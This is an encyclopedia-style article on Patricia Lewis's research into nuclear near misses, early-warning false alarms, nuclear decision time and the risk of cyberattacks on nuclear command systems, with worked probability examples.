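# Patricia Lewis on cyberattack, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons

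## Who is Patricia Lewis, and how are nuclear weapons commanded and controlled?

Patricia Lewis is a British and Irish nuclear physicist and arms-control specialist. She is best known for her research at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, into how a nuclear war could begin by mistake. With co-authors, she studied past incidents in which governments came close to using nuclear weapons (2014), then how a cyberattack could corrupt nuclear weapons systems (2018), and later nuclear decision-making as a complex system. The worry throughout this work is that a leader deciding whether to launch has to rely on what sensors, computers and advisers report, and may have only minutes to judge whether to believe it.

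### From physics to arms control

Lewis first learned about nuclear deterrence at age five, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to her interview with Chatham House's magazine, *Patricia Lewis: 'I learned about nuclear weapons before Santa Claus'* (2024). She took a doctorate in nuclear physics and by the mid-1980s was lecturing in physics at the University of Auckland. At the time, the United States was deploying cruise missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20s there, and Ronald Reagan had announced his "Star Wars" plan for missile defence. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Patricia Lewis* (2022), she recalled that she felt isolated so far from home and that she and two colleagues set up a New Zealand counterpart to the British group Scientists Against Nuclear Arms.

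She came back to Britain in 1986 intending to go into science journalism, but instead joined VERTIC, a new London centre for research on verification, as its information officer. She became its director in 1989. Verification means checking whether the parties to a treaty are doing what they promised. Inspectors count tanks at a base, satellites photograph missile silos, and seismometers detect underground explosions. The aim is to make it likely that any cheating large enough to matter is discovered while the other parties still have time to respond, though verification can't guarantee this.

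During the talks that produced the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, Lewis advised the British Foreign Office on verifying the cuts. The treaty limited the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy equipment that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep on the continent, and either side could in principle have moved or hidden some of it. VERTIC also wrote a large study on verifying a ban on nuclear tests. Lewis said the Swedish government presented it to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. This work is relevant to her later subject because a verification specialist and an officer looking at a missile warning both need to know how far to trust a reading, what else could have produced it and who might want to fake it.

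In July 1997 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, appointed Lewis director of UNIDIR, the UN's autonomous disarmament research institute in Geneva (United Nations, *Secretary-General Appoints Patricia Lewis of United Kingdom to Head UN Institute for Disarmament Research*, 1997). The work there ranged from small arms to space, and she has said that few of her contemporaries try to understand how these fields affect one another. She stayed until 2008, then became deputy director and scientist-in-residence at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. There she wrote a 2009 paper for an international commission. The paper approached nuclear weapons through their effects on people, drawing on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. She sees it as one of the roots of the later nuclear ban treaty, though she told the Wilson Center's interviewer that she never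 credits such an outcome to one person or one paper.

Lewis joined Chatham House in 2012 and was its research director for international security. The magazine described her as the outgoing director of the International Security Programme when she spoke to it in December 2024, and she has since left. As Lewis stressed in 2022, the institute itself takes no positions. Researchers publish under their own names, and a colleague may publish the opposite view. The findings of the nuclear studies are therefore those of Lewis and her co-authors, not Chatham House.

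Sources disagree about her role in the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which sat from 2014 to 2016. *Governing Board*, a page on the website of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes her as a commissioner. The commission's final report (Global Commission on Internet Governance, 2016) lists her in the secretariat, as co-director alongside Fen Osler Hampson. The report is more likely to be correct, because the commission is the better authority on its own staff.

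Lewis now works as an independent consultant in Cork, according to Lewis and Mian (2025), *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. She sits on the governing board of SIPRI, which makes strategic decisions about the institute's research. The Swedish government appointed her while she was still at Chatham House, according to SIPRI. She also sits on a board that advises the European Union's diplomatic service on space.

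Her most prominent recent role has been with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, as one of two scientists leading its Scientific Advisory Group. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, and 73 states had ratified it by September 2025, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The advisory group's 15 experts, who serve as individuals, elected Lewis and the Princeton physicist Zia Mian as co-chairs in March 2023. One of the group's proposals led the UN General Assembly to vote in 2024 for a new international study of the effects of nuclear war, with only France, Russia and the United Kingdom against. The study's 21-member panel is due to report in 2027.

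The biographies suggest that Lewis still co-chairs the group, but this is unclear. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the members' term runs until the last day of the treaty's first review conference. Jiji Press (2026) reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* that the conference closed in New York on 4 December 2026. Unless the member states have renewed her appointment, it has just ended.

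### From the first sensor to the launch crew

Specialists use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and to order or withhold their use. Early warning is the first stage of NC3, in which satellites, radars and analysis centres detect a possible missile attack and report it to decision-makers. More is publicly known about the American system than about any other, but its exact timings are secret and outsiders have only rough estimates.

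Missiles launched from Russian silos at the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. Within a minute or so of launch, American satellites in high orbits would detect the heat of the rocket exhaust. Computers on the ground would use that heat to work out where the missiles came from and roughly where they were going. The satellites could detect the exhaust for only a few minutes, because the engines would then burn out and the warheads would coast through space for most of the journey.

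The data go to ground stations and on to warning centres in Colorado. Officers of NORAD, a joint command of the United States and Canada, must then quickly judge whether the sensors are working properly and whether the tracks look like an attack on North America or like a test or satellite launch. They report how confident they are, taking into account what they know of the political situation, since a missile attack is less believable when there has been no crisis than in the middle of a war.

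At this point the warning is based only on heat. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, at least two independent kinds of sensor must confirm a warning of attack. In practice the second kind is radar. Large radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England would detect the missiles by bouncing radio waves off them, several minutes after the satellites did. Using both kinds of sensor helps because they fail in different ways. For example, sunlight reflecting off high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it would not show up on radar.

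Suppose, using invented figures, that satellites and radars each produced a convincing false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their faults were independent, both would err on the same day with a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one day in a million. That gain depends entirely on the faults being independent. If both streams of data pass through one computer, a single fault there can put the same phantom missiles on both displays, and the chance of a double false alarm is then at least as high as the chance of that fault. Nothing physically enforces the rule, either. Commanders can start consulting before the radars have detected anything, and a president could act on the satellite warning alone.

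If the warning still stands, duty officers bring senior commanders into an emergency conference by secure line, then the president and chief advisers. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, sets out the options. Advisers can argue, but under US procedure the president decides and needs nobody else's consent.

To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card to an officer in a military command centre. The code confirms the president's identity but not whether the attack is real. The command centre then sends the forces a short encrypted message naming the chosen plan and launch time, and the crews compare its codes with sealed ones in their own safes. In an underground launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and a second crew elsewhere normally has to do the same. Missiles can then leave their silos within a minute or two. Submarines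 need longer, perhaps a quarter of an hour, and no missile can be called back after launch.

### Always and never

Governments say they maintain all this for deterrence, which means stopping an adversary from doing something by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of a nuclear strike. For that threat to work, weapons and command links must be able to survive a first attack, and the adversary must believe that the leader would give the order to strike.

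Lewis doubts the second part where democracies are concerned. In the 2022 interview with the Wilson Center, she argued that their publics would probably not approve of using nuclear weapons, at first not even in retaliation, so the threat lacks credibility, while an autocrat's threat may well be credible. A defender of deterrence can reply that it works as long as the adversary is unwilling to take the chance, even if it doubts the threat. She also objected to the British habit of calling the weapons "the deterrent", a name that presupposes the disputed claim that they deter. She supports NATO and collective defence but objects to the nuclear part. The members of the ban treaty were blunter at their 2026 conference, where they denounced "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The nuclear-armed states reject that view and build their command systems on the premise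 that deterrence works.

Deterrence requires that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use, while safety requires that they never work otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft, a forged order or an officer acting alone. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. Giving more people the authority to launch makes retaliation more certain if the capital is destroyed, but it also means more people could launch in error. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack guards against a false alarm, but it takes minutes that would not be available in a real attack.

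Permissive action links, for example, are coded locks built into a weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, out of concern that an ally, a thief or a rogue officer might get hold of one. They serve the "never" side well against those dangers, at some risk that in wartime the code would fail to reach a crew with a valid order. They offer no protection if the president believes a false warning and orders a launch, because the codes will be genuine and will open the locks.

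A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive. If detection and a first assessment take five minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes another five, twenty minutes remain. In that time, radar has to confirm the attack, and officials have to find the president, assemble the conference and explain the options. Outside estimates usually leave less than ten minutes for the decision itself. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in fifteen minutes or less, which would leave almost no time to decide. Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

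The deadline is partly a choice, though, because it applies only if the president wants to launch the roughly 400 silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Supporters of keeping that option say it denies an attacker any hope of destroying the country's land-based missiles, and that command links might not survive a wait. But submarines at sea would survive, and a president willing to rely on them could wait until the first warheads landed, when it would be certain that the attack was real.

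Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines. Lewis described a prime minister leaving a letter on board that tells the commander what to do if London stops communicating. She called this very different from deciding at the time, as an American president might have to. The letter spares the prime minister from having to decide within minutes, but the commander still has to judge correctly why London has stopped communicating.

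Lewis uses the standard formula for risk, probability multiplied by impact. For nuclear weapons the impact is always high, so the risk is high even in quiet times, when the probability is low. She told the Wilson Center's interviewer that the probability rises sharply in a crisis, because people misread signals and act on bad information, and that "there's no small mistake" with these weapons. She based that judgement on her research into occasions when governments had nearly used nuclear weapons.

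## What did Lewis and colleagues learn from the times nuclear weapons were nearly used?

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis and Williams, with Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani, examined 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they judged that nuclear weapons had come close to being used. They concluded that nuclear use through error or misjudgement had been more likely than most people believed, and that one person's caution, often against the rules, had prevented it several times. It is hard to tell from these incidents how likely a nuclear war is, and historians dispute at least one of them.

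### Choosing the cases

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which people nearly used nuclear weapons because they had misjudged or misperceived something. Four come from the autumn of 1962, during and just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In one, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine to make it surface. Its captain thought war might already have begun and spoke of firing back with a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The other nine cases are the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, false alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, a NATO exercise in 1983, the failed Soviet coup of 1991, and crises between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001–02.

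Lewis and colleagues left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as the 1980 explosion of a missile in its Arkansas silo, and cases of missing uranium or plutonium. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought each side had escalated as a calculated hedge, not through misperception. A separate group of "sloppy practices" covers incidents such as a 2007 flight in which a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States, apparently without the crew knowing.

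Lewis and colleagues didn't apply these limits evenly. In 1973, according to an aide to one of Prime Minister Golda Meir's advisers, Israeli Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. They included this case, though it looks like a leader turning down a deliberate option, which is closer to Berlin than to a false alarm.

Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was limited. Governments classify these incidents, partly to protect secrets and perhaps partly to avoid embarrassment, and the people who made the mistakes have little reason to talk. The 13 cases might be the full set, or "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg". They knew of no case in China or North Korea, but warned readers not to take that as proof of safety. Britain and the United States feature heavily because they release more documents,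 so their prominence doesn't show that they are more prone to error.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a Soviet nuclear attack. The data came from an exercise tape that someone had left in the system. Officers checked the reading against early-warning radar, which had detected nothing. Charles Percy, a US senator visiting the headquarters, later recalled about six minutes of panic. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain that the world could come close to nuclear war without the president knowing. In 1980 NORAD changed its rules on how much evidence a launch on warning would require.

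The next alarm came at 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980. General William Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. He then called again and corrected the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telling the president when Odom called a third time: no other warning system had detected the missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip. (Elsewhere in their report, the authors attach Brzezinski's call to the 1979 alarm, so its date needs some care.)

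In both American cases, a separate source of data showed that the first warning was wrong. In the Soviet case of 1983, the officer on duty had no such source. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a colleague's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, an alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The false alarm came at a tense time. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for some time.

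Protocol required Petrov to pass the warning up immediately, which would have left the leadership eight to ten minutes to retaliate. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) reconstructed what he did next, mostly from interviews he gave years later. He checked the other satellites, and their readings matched. Bad weather ruled out a visual check, and no radar data backed up the warning. But Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Even the system's top reliability rating bothered him, since that rating shouldn't have been possible in those conditions. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later put the odds at 50/50. It took another 15 to 20 minutes to learn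 that he was right. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches.

Petrov may deserve less credit for preventing a nuclear war than popular accounts often give him. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone above him could also have concluded that the alarm was false. Unal and colleagues point out that the alert may have gone to the General Staff automatically, before he had judged it, and that Soviet policy was probably to wait for more evidence than a satellite warning. If so, his report was valuable advice to people who still had to make their own decisions. If he had told them the attack was real, that would have mattered a great deal, but nobody knows what they would have done.

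The last of the four incidents happened in peacetime, when relations between Russia and the West were fairly good. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than Norway's earlier rockets, and on Russian radar it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had sent its neighbours a letter five weeks earlier giving the launch site, the expected landing zones and a range of dates, but it apparently never reached the radar crew at Olenegorsk. Russian officers considered whether the single missile was meant to disable their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack.

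According to Lewis and colleagues, aides brought President Boris Yeltsin one of the three briefcases that Russia's leaders use to authorise a launch, and he spoke by phone with the chief of the General Staff for several minutes, until it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia. Unal and colleagues found it unclear when Yeltsin became involved. Experts told them in confidence of another version, in which officials staged the briefcase episode a day later to show off the readiness of the armed forces. Outsiders can't check this anonymous claim, but if it is true, the story loses its most alarming part. In both versions the radar worked, but its operators had not seen the letter giving notice of the rocket.

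### More decision-makers, or fewer?

Most of the 13 incidents happened when tension was already high, and Lewis and colleagues found that military exercises at such times can make things worse. Hotlines help only if both sides trust them and somebody answers. American officials failed to reach China by hotline in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001. Lewis and colleagues also doubt that organisations learn much from near misses, because they tend to blame individuals, keep the details secret and forget incidents that ended without harm.

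Lewis and colleagues mainly recommend giving decision-makers more time. Nuclear-armed states could take missiles off high alert, aim them at the ocean by default, store warheads apart from missiles and promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They acknowledge that this trades readiness for safety. They also want rival militaries to meet regularly, governments to avoid large exercises during crises, and everyone who handles nuclear weapons to learn what the weapons do to people. They want more people involved in nuclear decisions, perhaps through a "nuclear jury" that would represent society better than the present small elite.

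Lewis and colleagues admit that this last proposal doesn't fit well with the Petrov case. They argue that larger groups are generally better informed and more stable, and that indecision is welcome here because it uses up time. Yet they credit Petrov with reducing the danger by declining to pass on the alarm as real, which kept the decision away from more senior people. Similarly, in the American cases, they count it as a danger that leaders didn't know about the 1979 alarm, but then suggest that Brzezinski's delay in telling Carter may have been crucial.

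One way to reconcile these is to distinguish the people who can stop a launch from the people who can start one. Requiring another person's consent makes a mistaken launch less likely, as does letting an officer dismiss a bad warning. But both also make it more likely that nobody acts on a real warning or a valid order, which is the always/never dilemma again. Nor is it enough to require officers to behave like Petrov, because an officer with the same freedom and worse judgement could confirm a false alarm or dismiss a real attack.

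### Probability times consequence

To draw a conclusion about risk from the cases, Lewis and colleagues multiply probability by consequence, as Lewis still does. But in a footnote they quote a 1981 article by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who rejected using the product alone. Suppose one kind of disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and would kill 100 million people, while another happens every year and kills 1,000. Both products come to 1,000 deaths a year, but a country could live with the second indefinitely and might not survive the first. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a curve showing the chance of each level of damage, and a family of curves to describe risk fully.

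Lewis and colleagues accept some of this. They say that no single number can express risk, and they sort risks into low, medium and high. But nuclear use then rates as "high" at almost any probability above zero, which they more or less accept in their conclusion, writing that "whatever the probability, this is no small risk". That may be reason enough to worry about nuclear weapons, though it doesn't help a government choose between, say, taking missiles off alert and buying better radars, because the choice depends on how much each would lower the probability.

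They also cite an official attempt to set an acceptable probability. In 1955 a US Army office proposed that the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb detonating by accident within the United States should be 1 in 100,000 a year. For an atomic bomb it proposed 1 in 125. The passage that the authors quote gives no period for the second figure. If it is also a yearly chance, and stays the same each year, the chance of at least one accidental detonation over 50 years is

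1 − (124/125)^50 ≈ 0.33

or about 33 per cent. This is only an illustration of how a small yearly chance adds up. The figure was a limit that an office was willing to tolerate, not an estimate of the real danger, and it concerned bombs going off by accident. It has no bearing on how likely a president is to order a launch after a false warning.

### Was the probability higher than people believed?

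Lewis and colleagues say "with certainty" that the probability of nuclear use through accident, error or misjudgement was higher than expected. A few pages later they say that nobody will ever be able to quantify how close the world has come. These claims are compatible, because we can know that a probability is higher than people expected without knowing its value. But the first claim depends on what people expected, and Lewis and colleagues cite no earlier estimate for comparison. The cases give anyone who assumed that such alarms never happened a good reason to revise their estimate upwards, but they may change little for an officer who had always expected occasional false alarms.

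A near miss is also ambiguous evidence, because it shows that one safeguard failed and another held. At NORAD in 1979 and 1980, the safeguard that held was the one the designers intended, a check against other sensors, and nobody had to break a rule. Lewis and colleagues' emphasis on luck and disobedience fits the cases of Petrov and Arkhipov much better than those at NORAD.

The 13 incidents give only a rough idea of how likely nuclear use was. If each had the same independent chance p of ending in nuclear use, the chance that all 13 would end harmlessly is (1 − p)^13. If p were 50 per cent, that would be about 1 in 8,000, so a p that high is hard to believe. But 13 harmless endings would have a probability of 25 per cent if p were 10 per cent, and 88 per cent if p were 1 per cent, so the record can't do much to distinguish between those two values. At 13 incidents in about 40 years, the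 yearly chance of nuclear use would be roughly 3 per cent with the higher value and 0.3 per cent with the lower. Any estimate is even less reliable because the real cases were neither equally dangerous nor independent (several belong to the same crisis). There is also no complete count of incidents, and the estimate would rise if secret ones were included and fall if known ones turned out to be exaggerated.

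Able Archer 83 may be one of the near misses whose danger has been exaggerated. From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for ordering a nuclear attack. Soviet intelligence was running a project called RYaN to look for signs of a Western first strike, and even asked agents in Britain to monitor blood banks. Soviet planners feared that NATO might use an exercise as cover, and Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert. Lewis and colleagues count this as a near miss, but they also report evidence against calling it one. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked at the Soviet General Staff, said there was never a war scare in its headquarters, and Lewis and colleagues couldn't establish that the Soviet movements were a response to the exercise.

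The historian Miles (2020) rejects the story in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, arguing that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. Miles (2021) put the case to a wider audience in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. If he is right, the list would drop to 12 cases and the advice about exercises would lose its main Cold War example, though Lewis and colleagues also cite a large Indian exercise in 1986–87 that alarmed Pakistan. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and September 1983 would still count, because people on the spot had to deal with a specific wrong warning, whatever their leaders feared.

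### The complexity lens

Lewis's later work moved away from counting incidents. In *Nuclear disarmament: Thinking outside the silo*, Lewis (2021) introduced a new approach to mapping the complexity of nuclear arms control. She began with the Covid pandemic, which had delayed a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so given a new US administration time to repair relations with Russia over arms control. The delay is a fair example of how events far outside the nuclear field can change what is possible within it. In a later article written during the war in Ukraine, *The state of nuclear disarmament and future challenges*, she argued that disarmament needs to be part of an approach to security that also covers conventional forces, space and cyber security.

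The fullest account of the complexity lens is in the 2022 paper that re-examined Petrov's alarm. Beyza Unal wrote it with Julia Cournoyer, Calum Inverarity and Yasmin Afina. Lewis commented on drafts but was not an author.

Unal and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system may have thousands of parts, but it behaves in regular ways, so engineers can analyse it and write procedures for it. In a complex system the parts interact so much that nobody can predict from them how the whole will behave, and a small change can have large effects. They also call nuclear policy a "wicked problem", a term the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. People facing a wicked problem disagree about what the problem is, every attempted solution changes the situation, and there is no final test of whether a solution worked. Lewis had described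 nuclear weapons in the same terms in a 2019 book chapter.

Lewis and colleagues looked for points at which past incidents could have gone differently. Their best example comes from Able Archer. When Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, learned that Soviet forces had raised their alert, his commander asked whether American forces should do the same. Perroots advised waiting. If American forces had raised their alert, Soviet officers might have taken that as confirmation of their fears and raised their own further. Such a spiral would have come from each side reacting sensibly to the other, not from any single faulty part. Perroots later said he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert.

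Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, questions whether the term fits nuclear command systems. In New Paradigms Forum's *Complexity and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, he argues that a country's forces and command system are mostly complicated rather than complex, because their parts are connected but don't adapt much to one another. This seems right about the equipment. A faulty chip is an ordinary engineering problem, and explaining the NORAD alarms requires no new science. The concept of complexity is more useful for understanding two rival states in a crisis, because their officers do adapt to what they see the other side doing.

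Unal and colleagues say that the debate over which incidents were really close calls is "not pertinent" to their analysis. This is only partly convincing. They don't need to decide how near Yeltsin came to ordering a launch in 1995 to show that the outcome depended on a letter reaching a radar station. But the debate does matter for Able Archer, because their lesson is that Soviet leaders misread the exercise, and if Miles is right, they didn't. It is also easy to imagine a path to disaster, but that doesn't show how likely the path was.

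Lewis and colleagues' broadest advice is that policymakers should adopt "system of systems" thinking. This is close to untestable, and by their own definition a wicked problem has no final test. Some of their narrower proposals could be tested. They want officers to train for judgement under pressure as well as for following checklists, and they discuss "noise audits", in which an organisation gives many people the same case separately and measures how much their answers differ. A military could run one with a simulated missile warning, then see whether training led officers both to accept fewer false alarms and to dismiss fewer real attacks. They also want new centres through which nuclear and non-nuclear states would notify each other of launches, and they note that Norway and Russia still have none. The two countries could send a practice notice and time how long it takes to reach the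 crew at Olenegorsk. Such a test in December 1994 might have exposed the problem before the rocket was launched.

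## How could a cyberattack lead to the use of nuclear weapons?

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were accidents, but an attacker inside the same computers could choose what they displayed and when. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Lewis and Unal gave the 1979 exercise tape at NORAD as an example of what a cyberattack might look like. Their chapter is in *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), which Borrie, Caughley and Wan edited for UNIDIR.

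Unal and Lewis published a longer version, *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, at Chatham House in January 2018. They argue that engineers designed the first nuclear weapons systems when computers were primitive and hardly anyone worried about hackers. Every digital part that engineers have added since may give an attacker another way in. Unal and Lewis say that technology makes old nuclear risks worse, particularly the risk that leaders will act on false information, though they don't say that technology is the main risk.

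### What could an attacker reach?

Both publications list the same 13 areas exposed to cyberattack. Four are communication links: between command centres, between allied command centres, from command posts to missiles and the submarines or other platforms that carry them, and from missiles back to the systems that track them. Six involve information: intelligence analysis centres, targeting data loaded before launch, live targeting data from satellites, live targeting data from ground stations, weather data, and the positions of launch platforms. (Weather matters partly because submarine crews use water temperature and salinity to stay hidden.) The other three are transport, the laboratories and plants that build the weapons, and robotic or autonomous systems.

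The list doesn't name early-warning satellites and radars, which is odd because the worst outcome described in the 2018 report could begin with them. The report covers them separately and says that an attacker who compromised a few key warning sites would at the very least destroy confidence in dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack.

An attacker could interfere with information in several ways. Suppose a radar station reports three objects in flight. Data manipulation would change the report so that headquarters reads 300. Spoofing would send headquarters a false report that seems to come from the radar. Jamming would block the channel so that headquarters receives nothing. Jamming at least shows officers that something is wrong, whereas they may see no reason to question altered or invented data. Militaries have long used non-digital forms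 of such interference. In the early 1960s, American forces fed false images to Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to test the equipment and its operators.

Many missiles and their launch platforms also take position and timing data from satellites. Lewis and Unal describe a 2016 accident in which a software fault made 15 GPS satellites broadcast times that were wrong by 13 microseconds. Telecommunications companies had thousands of system errors over the next 12 hours. Although this was not an attack, it shows how far a tiny error can spread when many systems rely on one source.

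### How could an attacker get in?

Governments often protect sensitive computers with an air gap, which means keeping them off the internet and other outside networks. These computers can still be attacked, because staff have to carry files, updates and test equipment to them. The standard example is Stuxnet, malicious software that interfered with Iranian uranium centrifuges at Natanz. Unal and Lewis say it crossed the air gap on a thumb drive.

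Stuxnet is also evidence of how hard such an attack is. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, treats it as an American and Israeli operation that took many years and extensive intelligence work, and expects nuclear command systems to be harder targets than centrifuges. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that it did limited damage and killed nobody. Unal and Lewis also cite a 2016 experiment in which Israeli researchers extracted data from an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fans. That method would be useful to a spy, but it does not show that an attacker could make a false missile attack appear on a general's screen.

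Submarines have a natural air gap when submerged, but they receive some signals at sea, and contractors connect equipment to them in port for repairs and tests. According to Unal and Lewis, a US Navy submarine that receives a launch order at an unexpected time must surface and validate it. This makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it takes time and could reveal the submarine's position during a real war.

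Attackers can also get in through suppliers, long before a component reaches a base. Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and most countries buy computer chips on the world market. Software companies often keep a way into their products to fix them, and a hacker who finds it can use it too. Intruders broke into the networks of General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010, and Lockheed Martin suffered a significant attack in 2011. More recently, the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the US nuclear weapons agency had little assurance that its subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. These cases mostly concern the theft of information, which Lewis and Unal note need not lead to danger. Sabotage of a component would be much more serious, but there is less public evidence of it.

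### A false warning

A cyberattack could most directly cause a nuclear war by leading leaders to believe a false warning and launch. Dual phenomenology exists to prevent this. A calculation with invented figures, which is this reference's own and not Unal and Lewis's, shows how well it works and how it could fail.

Let the chance of a real attack on any given day be one in a million. Each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and detects a real attack 99 per cent of the time. Over 100 million days there would be 100 real attacks, and one sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a single alarm is real is therefore

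99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. Now require both sensors to raise the alarm. They would both detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and if their errors are independent, both would give a false alarm on only one day in the whole period. The chance that a double alarm is real is

98 / (98 + 1) ≈ 0.99

or about 99 per cent. A president who received this warning would have good reason to believe it.

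But suppose one intrusion can feed both sensors' data, so that both displays show the same invented attack. The days on which this happens have to be added to the false alarms:

| Faked double alarms per 100 million days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

If a successful deception is as likely as a real attack, a double alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real, yet the displays look the same as when it was 99 per cent reliable. A crisis doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a real attack more likely but also gives others more reason to fake one. The chance that the alarm is real depends mainly on how likely a real attack is relative to a successful deception.

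An intruder could also silence one sensor during a real attack. With these figures, an alarm from just one of the two sensors would mean only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, so officers would probably dismiss it.

None of this shows how likely a double deception is. Radars and satellites are different systems, and getting into both, or into a point where their data meet, might be extremely difficult. Officers also consider things the calculation leaves out, such as whether the apparent attack makes sense. Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, although a well-informed intruder would know to fake a larger one.

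### Doubt about one's own weapons

Unal and Lewis describe malicious software that stays inactive until some event triggers it, such as the arrival of a launch order. A government might not find it for years, if ever. If the government suspects its systems contain such software, it can't be sure that its weapons would work, and neither can allies who rely on them for protection.

One reason doubt might lead a government to use nuclear weapons is that leaders who fear losing control of their forces may want to launch while they still can. Lindsay calls this "use it or lose it" but observes that it isn't strictly rational. Launching would still bring retaliation, so a government whose position is getting worse should be more willing to negotiate. He therefore thinks panic or some other error of judgement would have to play a part.

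Doubt can also make leaders more careful. Lewis and Unal say that Petrov was right not to trust his computers, and the same distrust would protect against a faked warning by giving an officer a reason to wait. But a president who distrusts the link to the missiles may feel pressure to launch early.

Discovering an intruder could be dangerous too. In a 2009 study that Futter quotes, William Owens, Kenneth Dam and Herbert Lin insisted on separating cyberattack, which is destructive, from cyberexploitation, which gathers intelligence. The distinction is sound, but a victim may not be able to tell which one it faces, because spies and saboteurs use much the same methods to get in. Lindsay notes that Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. A state that finds foreign software in its command network during a crisis may assume it is there for an attack, even if the other side only wanted to gather intelligence.

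### Secret sabotage and overconfidence

Unal and Lewis also warn that one state might secretly disable another's nuclear weapons, leaving both too confident. The attacker would think it was safe from retaliation, while the victim would believe its weapons still worked and see no reason to back down. Lindsay, who developed the idea with Erik Gartzke, calls this the "cyber commitment problem". He lists 21 ways cyber operations could raise the risk of nuclear escalation and considers this one the most dangerous.

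Normally a state shows its strength so that its opponent will give way without a fight. But a state can't reveal an advantage gained through a cyberattack without losing it, because the victim would then repair its systems.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 20 points by fighting a war, whoever won. If both expect an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 20 = 30 points from war. Many settlements would give both sides more than that. Now suppose one state secretly sabotages the other and puts its own chance of winning at 95 per cent. It expects 95 − 20 = 75 points from war and won't settle for less. The victim doesn't know about the sabotage, so it still expects 30. Together they want at least 105 points, but there are only 100 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

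A nuclear war would do far more damage than this, which should leave more room for a settlement. The danger remains if the attacker believes its sabotage will spare it most of that damage, while the victim thinks the attacker is bluffing and offers too little. Lindsay adds that the attacker might be wrong about how well the sabotage worked. It would then start a war against an opponent that could still retaliate.

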